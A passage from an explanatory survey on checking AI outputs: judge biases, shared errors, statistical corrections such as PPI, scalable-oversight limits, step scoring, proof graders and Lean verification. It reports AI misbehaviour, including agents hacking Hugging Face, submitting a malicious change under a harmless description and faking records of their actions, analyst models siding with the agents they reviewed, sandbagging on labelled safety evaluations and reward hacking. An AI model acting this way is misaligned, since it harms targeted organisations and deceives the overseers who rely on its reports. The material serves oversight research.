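The tests work best when they change one thing at a time. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks, or 72%. But the answers came from two different models, and the study also describes shuffling their order between trials. The 72% could partly reflect a preference for one model's answers, depending on how the study counted the results. Swapping the order within each pair and counting how often the verdict changes avoids this problem. Tripathi and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and combined the results.

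Telling the judge to ignore a feature is not enough to stop it from affecting the verdict. Tripathi and colleagues told judges in their formatting test not to let length influence them, but the smaller judges still often preferred the wordier answer.

Test cases should also be as hard to tell apart as the real ones. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores had a 0.47 correlation with the reference scores. Adding obviously bad answers raised the correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between good ones.

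### When judges share their mistakes

A judge that prefers its own outputs can be replaced with a different model, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less useful.

Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they match on 82% of cases by chance. An existing measure called error consistency, k, takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

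k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each make 1,000 mistakes on the same 10,000 outputs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of outputs and share 100 mistakes, so the second judge would disagree with 900 of the first judge's mistakes. If they agree on 95% of outputs instead, k is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. They then share 750 mistakes, and the second judge disagrees with only 250 of the first judge's mistakes.

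Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions and called the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong options. CAPA counts only agreement on the same option. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice. It uses the same fraction as k, with these two quantities:

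Observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

Chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(m − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and m is the number of options. The sum covers all the options in a question. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

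Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

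Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In a separate experiment, strong models gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike. All these results are correlations. They also come from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025, so they do not establish how similar today's best models are when they judge long reports or agents' transcripts.

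A user can measure how many mistakes two candidate judges share by running both on cases with known answers. *Who can we trust?* combines several judges and gives more weight to those it estimates to be reliable, but no weighting can correct a mistake that all of them make. In such cases, running the code or consulting an expert is likely to help more than adding another model's vote.

### How long a trained judge stays accurate

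Instead of prompting a general model, a developer can fine-tune a smaller one on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. The fine-tuned judge can match a larger model at lower cost, but its training examples come from the models and questions available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those models and questions change.

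Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The researchers divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group. They then trained three judges by each of three methods, making nine combinations. The results below are for olympiad-style mathematics problems.

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on the stronger models' answers also did worse on the weaker models' answers. Stronger models' errors may be harder to spot, but that would not explain the second result, so the mismatch between the answers judges were trained on and the answers they judge seems to be at least part of the cause.

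Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved the judges' accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the older answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers also helped, and for two of the three judges it worked about as well on those answers as training from scratch.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions missing from their training than on new answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy, even if every answer is new. It is safest to retest the judge whenever there is a change in the model it checks or the subject of the work.

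### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

Transluce, which studied coding agents' misbehaviour in real sessions, plans to train a model to investigate other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes the plan. A user would ask a question in ordinary language, such as when a model deliberately underperforms. The oversight model would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce cases that meet it, which the user could verify by running the code.

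The method expresses each question as a Python program that runs experiments on the model under study. In Steinhardt's example, the program gives the model the same kind of tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation. A judge rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the replies to the labelled tasks are worse by more than 1.5 points. Transluce would run many varied programs of this kind, then train the oversight model to predict some of their outputs from the others. It would next train the oversight model with reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and then fine-tune it to answer people's questions.

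The plan is attractive because running a program gives the training answer automatically. Steinhardt says that the training data can therefore never be "wrong". The data would correctly record what the program reported, but the program may be a poor measure of what the user wanted to know. In the example, one language model writes the tasks and another rates the replies, so a biased rating could look like deliberate underperformance. The plan also relies on the hypothesis that such programs can express any well-defined oversight question. The training would use experiments on a particular model, so each new model would presumably need new experiments.

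### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In July and August 2026 they spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had come to hack the AI company Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. If each transcript were only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read all the transcripts, which is 36 years of full-time work.

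The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents instead, which often directed large groups of other agents. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and random samples, and wrote reports. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of API credits (payment for access to the model), which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

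The analysts could test some of their results, including their estimates of when actions took place. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysts estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. They then hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the other known times, with a median error of about 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied 20 true times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of these.

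Searches for misconduct were less reliable. One search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked records of their own actions, but it missed several cases that the investigators knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour altogether. The analysts also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

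The analysts' judgement was a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, its assessment was even further from their own. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

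GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no specific sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out and doubted they would have noticed. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much to check in full, so the investigators often had to trust them. The investigators believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no team of people could have covered the material in the time available.

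OpenAI also limited the investigation. It set the dates, agreed on a list of seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. It did not let the investigators query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. During the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The set they received for the third visit raised the coverage to a little over 90%, and they substantially revised their account.

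## Making a few human labels go further

Suppose the company with 10,000 technical reports can afford expert review of only 200 and wants to know what share of all the reports are good. The experts' verdicts are reliable, but 200 is a small sample. A language model could judge every report cheaply, but if it is too strict or too lenient, its average will be wrong however many reports it reads. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sets of verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a way to use machine-learning predictions in science, building on older methods from survey sampling.

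### Correcting the judge's average

The company draws 200 reports at random for the experts to assess and has the judge assess all 10,000. It averages the judge's verdicts on the 9,800 reports the experts did not see, then subtracts the judge's average error on the 200 they did see.

Suppose the judge approves 74% of the 9,800 other reports. In the sample of 200, it approves 154 (77%) and the experts approve 164 (82%), so its approval rate there is 5 points too low. Adding those 5 points to 74% gives a corrected estimate of 79%. If the true share is 80%, this is closer than the experts' 82%. The judge approved more of the sample than of the other reports, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, and the correction accounts for this.

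In symbols, f(x) is the judge's verdict on output x and y is the expert's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. There are n outputs with both verdicts and N with only the judge's:

Estimate = (average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − y over the n outputs)

Variance = Var(f) / N + Var(f − y) / n

The first part of the variance almost disappears when there are many machine verdicts. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies between outputs. For yes/no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of that error, Var(f − y), as the share of outputs the judge gets wrong minus the square of its average error. If the judge is wrong on 11% of reports and 6 points too strict overall, this is 0.11 − 0.0036, or about 0.106. The experts' own verdicts have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the judge helps. If the judge were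 wrong on 20% of reports with no overall bias, the error variance would be 0.20, and the company would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight, λ:

Estimate = (average of y over n) + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)], which the company can estimate from its data. In the example it is about 0.63, so the estimate becomes 82 + 0.63 × (74 − 77), or about 80%. With the best weight and very many machine verdicts, the variance is:

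Variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With a true quality of 80%, the experts' 200 labels alone have a standard error of √(0.16 / 200), or 2.8 points. If ρ is 0.7, the variance is multiplied by 1 − 0.49, or 0.51, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. The company would have needed about 392 expert labels (200 / 0.51) to get the same precision without the judge. This assumes unlimited machine verdicts. With 9,800, the equivalent is 385 expert labels, so having the judge read more reports would help little. The original method, without the weight, would have been equivalent to about 300 expert labels.

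A company can use the same formula to work out how many human labels to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that matching the precision of n* human labels takes at least n* × (1 − ρ²) human labels, however many outputs the judge evaluates. If ρ is 0.7, matching 200 labels takes at least 102. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7 (ρ is about 0.84), so the minimum is 60, and 65 human labels with 2,000 machine verdicts are enough.

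### What the correction depends on

The experts must label a random sample of reports. If they label only the shortest reports, they measure the judge's error only on short reports. The judge must also be independent of the labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting the judge's prompt after glancing at its disagreements with the experts breaks this condition. The judge then does better on the labelled reports than on the rest, and the correction comes out too small. Improving the judge therefore requires a separate set of labels.

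Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Even with 30 labels, a judge that is wrong on 5% of outputs has about a one in five chance of matching the experts on all of them, and PPI would then treat it as never wrong. When a judge matches every label, he suggests adding two invented disagreements per system, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

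In his simulations, the gain from using the judge became worthwhile at a squared correlation of about 0.4, where 100 human labels were as useful as roughly 150 without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge was not worth using.

A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correcting. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, using tests that should report a false difference 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale, uncorrected verdicts from biased judges produced the most false differences when a standard agreement score was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A consistent judge probably has too little random noise to mask a small bias. Higher agreement reduced the problem for yes/no verdicts, but a judge with a score of 0.81 could still produce false differences 37% of the time. Arawjo deliberately biased these judges, so the rates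 are not typical, but an agreement score alone doesn't show whether a real judge has such a bias.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Developers most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when a model is more capable than its judge, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

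Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The true verdicts and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge is right on at least half the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model gets right.

The last assumption compares accuracy at judging with accuracy at the task, so it fits best where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

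The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate from given data. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI with the best weight reaches this minimum, so no unbiased method can make human labels count for more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number.

The last step is to find the highest correlation such a judge can have with the truth. Suppose the model gets a share b of outputs right. The correlation is highest when the judge is also right on a share b and all its mistakes are rejections of good outputs. The squared correlation ρ² is then (2b − 1) / 2b, so the multiplier 1 / (1 − ρ²) equals 2b, which is always below 2.

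For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is therefore 1.6, so 200 labels can count for at most 320. The best judge that is no more accurate than the model rejects the 20% of outputs that are bad, but also another 20% that are good. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and people still have to find out which half. The earlier example reached 392 because its judge was more accurate than the model. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a yes/no judge needs to be right on at least 86% of outputs to reach a correlation of 0.7.

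The limit is much lower if the model is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. For yes/no questions, the multiplier is at most 1.125, so 200 labels count for no more than 225. The judge's uncorrected verdicts would also rank such models backwards. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and two such models are right on 85% and 90%. If the judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, it scores the models at 95% and 90% respectively, because the more accurate model disagrees with it more often.

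Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible multiplier for real models. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, each judge answered the questions itself and marked other models' answers against its own. The multiplier was below 2, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was also below 2 when GPT-4 compared chatbots' replies on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. All these models are old, but the theorem holds for any model and judge that meet its assumptions.

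### What escapes the limit

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more human labels. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes allows a multiplier of up to four. A developer might get a more accurate judge by using a stronger model, training a specialised judge on plentiful data, or letting the judge run code. A critic, which is a model that looks for faults and reports them to the judge, would also help if it made the judge accurate enough. These methods all work best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Many companies also use cheaper models that are weaker than the best available judge, and the limit does not apply to those.

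Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no helps less. Dorner and colleagues showed that the limit of 2 also applies to PPI with these scores, again when the judge is no more accurate than the model being tested. When they used the probabilities that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each MMLU answer, the multiplier rose, but it stayed below 2 when the model being tested was the stronger Claude 3.5.

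The limit also applies only to estimating a model's average quality. A company that wants to know which of two models is better can estimate the difference between them directly, and some of the judge's errors may cancel out. In one simulation, a judge that was right only 60% of the time ranked models almost perfectly because its mistakes were random and did not favour any model. Real judges' mistakes are rarely random in this way, as the reversed ranking shows. The theorem also does not limit how well a judge can pick out individual outputs for people to check.

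### Random and stratified samples

A random sample is the simplest way to choose which outputs people label, and its average needs no adjustment. But it can waste labels on outputs that the judge already grades reliably. A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups, such as subjects, and takes a random sample from each. People can then label more outputs in the groups where the judge is less reliable.

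Kim works through a case with two groups of 500 outputs, where the judge's squared correlation with people is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A bad split, with 150 labels from the group the judge handles well and 45 from the other, takes 195.

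The savings over equal sampling rates are usually small. In Kim's comparisons, they reach 12.9% with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1, but barely exceed 2% with 0.6 and 0.3. Stratifying also does little to overcome the factor-of-two limit. Dorner and colleagues treated MMLU's 57 subjects as separate groups, and the multiplier stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

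Other ways of sampling may help more when the aim is to measure the judge instead of the model. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven sampling methods in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* and estimated the agreement between the judge and people up to 41% more precisely than with random samples.

### Sending on cases where models disagree

A company may also want people to review and correct the outputs most likely to be wrong. A model's own uncertainty can help identify these outputs, but not when the model is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model could help detect those confident errors.

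The main measure, cross-model perplexity, uses the probability that the second model assigns to each token of the first model's answer. If the second model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Less probable answers score higher. A related measure, cross-model entropy, records how widely the second model spreads its probabilities at each point in the answer, regardless of which token the first model chose. Both take little compute because the second model only reads the answer. Another method needs more compute because the second model writes its own answer, which is then checked for a match with the first. The table also includes a method that uses only the first model, sampling ten answers and measuring how much their meanings vary.

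Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Perplexity | Entropy | Second model's own answer | Ten answers from first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
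| TriviaQA (factual questions), with source text | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, without source text | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Perplexity was most useful on MMLU, where it averaged 0.73 across all pairs, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be more capable than the first. Some of the best results came from pairs of similar-sized models from different developers, presumably because they made different mistakes. A more capable second model did help on TriviaQA with the source text. On TriviaQA without the source text, the first model's own uncertainty was slightly better than perplexity on average (0.78 against 0.75).

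For mathematics, having the second model solve the problem worked far better. This takes more computation than having it read an answer, but it costs much less than half an hour of an expert's time, so it is probably the better way to decide what experts should see.

The signal fails when both models make the same mistake. With Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA with the source text, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana tested only small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on short questions with known answers, so the same scores may not hold for agents' long transcripts. They suggest sending suspicious answers to people but did not test this.

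### Reweighting labels from difficult cases

If people review a disproportionate number of difficult outputs, the simple average of their verdicts will make the model look worse than it is. Suppose two models disagree about 2,000 of the company's 10,000 reports, and experts would approve 40% of those and 90% of the other 8,000. The true share of good reports is 80%, but if experts review 100 reports from each group, they will approve about 40 and 90, for an average of 65%.

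To correct this, the company weights each label by the number of reports it represents. Each disputed report in the sample stands for 20 and each undisputed one for 80, so the estimate is (40 × 20 + 90 × 80) / 10,000, or 80%. Reviewing a larger share of the disputed reports also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the experts review 40 disputed and 160 undisputed reports, in proportion to each group's size.

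Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, generalise this by giving every output its own probability of review, π(x). Their estimate starts from the judge's verdict on every output and adds the measured error on each one that people review, divided by its probability of review:

Estimate = average over all outputs of [f(x) + (y − f(x)) × r / π(x)]

Here r is 1 if people review the output and 0 if they don't. If every output has the same probability of being reviewed, this is ordinary PPI. The estimate is most precise when that probability is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind. In the best case Zrnic and Candès report, their method needed less than a fifth of the labels required by methods that use no machine predictions.

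The method depends on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong. If an output had a 1% chance of review and the review finds that the judge was wrong, that error counts 100 times. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show the problem with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval rating. They trained the predictor on too little data for its uncertainty scores to be reliable, and sampling by those scores did worse than sampling at random. They address this by moving the sampling probabilities closer to equal, and further when the scores are less trustworthy. In the survey example, this did better than sampling purely by uncertainty or purely at random.

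Every output also needs some chance of review. If experts see only the reports on which the models disagree, they cannot find the mistakes both models share, however their labels are weighted. In the earlier example, the two judges made 1,000 mistakes each and shared 750, and experts would see none of those 750.

Rare faults are hard to count even with the right weights. The checker that flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts passed the other 9,425, of which 20 were bad. If reviewers read 100 of those 9,425 at random, about four times in five they will find no bad ones and estimate that the checker missed nothing. If they find one, they will estimate that it missed about 94. To find ten of the 20, they would have to read about half of the 9,425.

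## Breaking work into parts that can be checked

Statistical corrections reduce the number of expert verdicts needed, but each verdict still requires an expert who can judge a whole report. If a report is too long or technical for that, reviewers can divide it into claims small enough to check, then combine the results.

Suppose one of the company's reports recommends a new cooling system for its data centre because the system would cut electricity costs by 20%. A reviewer may not be able to tell whether the recommendation is sound, but can ask whether the report's meter readings match the originals, whether the savings follow from them, and whether the costs include installation. The reviewer can split some of these questions further, until each concerns a single figure or source.

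### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person divides a question into subquestions, passes them to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the person's final answer directly. The person can then pass it harder subquestions in the next round, so the final answers improve and the cycle repeats.

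At first the model can do almost nothing, so the reviewer of the cooling report checks single figures unaided and the model learns to copy those verdicts. Once the model can check a figure, the reviewer can use it to check a whole table, and the model then learns to check tables in a single step. At each stage, the reviewer and several copies of the model together need to do only slightly better than one copy alone. The reviewer also decides how to weigh the answers, for example by judging how much disruption a 20% saving justifies, and the model learns these preferences from the same examples.

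Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 repeats of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. A question about 40 shuffles can be divided into where the item is after the first 20 and where an item in that position goes after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so the experiment is no evidence that people can divide real tasks this way.

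*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method for scoring work, called recursive reward modelling. Suppose the company wants to train a model to write its reports. It first trains assistants on narrower jobs that people can score directly, such as recomputing a table or checking that a source supports a claim. Reviewers then score whole reports with the assistants' help. The company uses these scores to train a reward model, then uses that to train the report-writing model, as in RLHF. Once trained, the report-writing model could help people evaluate something harder, such as a research programme.

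The reviewers' questions have to cover everything that matters. If nobody asks whether a report left out an unfavourable trial, the writer can earn a higher score by omitting it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for gaps. The method also assumes that evaluating work with help is easier than producing it.

### How small errors add up

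Suppose the cooling report makes 100 claims, and a checker has a 99% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For that chance to be 95%, the checker would need a 99.95% chance of judging each claim correctly.

The consequences depend on which way the checker errs. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, 63% of flawless reports will get at least one false alarm. But if it misses 1% of bad claims, it has a 99% chance of catching the only bad claim in a report. A reviewer can deal with the false alarms by rechecking the flagged claims, about one per flawless report.

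Errors can do more damage in amplification, where the answers at one level become training data for the next. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, at each level of difficulty, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model at the level below, because every answer relied on several others. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow from level to level or training can reduce them.

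Repeating each check helps if the mistakes are independent. A majority of three checks, each 99% reliable, is right 99.97% of the time, which raises the chance that 100 verdicts are all correct from 37% to 97%. If all three checks make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 37%.

### Scoring the steps or the result

A model's reasoning can be divided in the same way. Process supervision scores each step, while outcome supervision scores only the final result and therefore rewards a solution in which two errors cancel out.

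In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared training a model to judge each step of a solution with training it to judge only the final answer. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Another model learned to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right.

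Each model then chose the best of 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. The step scorer chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome scorer 63.8%, while taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. This comparison was uneven because the two scorers had trained on different solutions. The researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on the same solutions, with labels from the large step scorer, and step scoring still did better.

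Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct penalises long solutions. A 100-step solution scores 0.37 if each step is given a 99% chance of being correct, which is lower than the 0.42 for a three-step solution with only a 75% chance for each step.

Lightman and colleagues used their scorers only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training on step scores has had mixed results. According to *VeriGate* (2026), step scorers help a model learn which parts of its reasoning led to success, but training a model directly on their scores can lead to reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

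Step scoring is also harder to apply to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the task's outcome. Relying on the outcome loses much of the advantage of scoring steps. For reasoning that software can check, some researchers now train step scorers with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

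### Learned proof graders

Many mathematical problems require a proof rather than a final answer that can be compared with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The model learned to list a proof's faults and then grade it, and it received more reward the closer its grade was to the experts'.

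The grader could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the grade. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality score of the grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied those quality scores, so some of the improvement may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

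Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and DeepSeek used this to label new proofs automatically. The grader analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the analyses that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

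On the hardest problems, the finished model revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Without training to check its own work, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws.

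Passing many checks by one model is weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent checks. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if no check found an error. Human graders reviewed a sample of 600 proofs, rejecting 8.7% of those the model had accepted and accepting 18.1% of those it had rejected. If each check had independently missed half of the bad proofs, only one bad proof in 256 would have passed all eight, and fewer than 1% of the accepted proofs would have been bad. The eight checks therefore seem to share many mistakes, although the human graders may have made some too. Even a single check that found an error was informative, since the graders accepted only 68% of the proofs that had passed the other seven.

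Combining grades from different models can improve their correlation with human grades. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared model and human grades on 90 proofs. A single grade from the model Nemotron correlated at 0.56 with the human grade, and the average of five correlated at 0.73. Combining Nemotron with Google's Gemini raised the correlation above 0.8. But Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 7, so changing the grader partway through a comparison could create a false difference.

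Good graders can be inexpensive. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost. *QED-Nano* (2026) also used a small open model as its grader, and found that adding a reference proof to the marking scheme made the grades slightly worse. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reduced the human labelling needed to train a grader more than twelvefold by combining several models' verdicts with human audits.

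### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so errors don't accumulate in long proofs the way they would with a 99% reliable checker.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had developed the 17-million-line Lean proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct.

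The certification answered four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
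| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

The last question matters because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Two of the other checkers have been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three. An audit also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs that anyone with about 100 GB of memory can rerun.

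People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Mathlib's version is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in minutes, although its meaning also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their argument.

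It is easy to make small mistakes in a statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves the statement, but it still compiles. This mistake would be noticed because no proof could pass. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to prove.

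Some statements take much longer to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. According to Xena, nobody had yet claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

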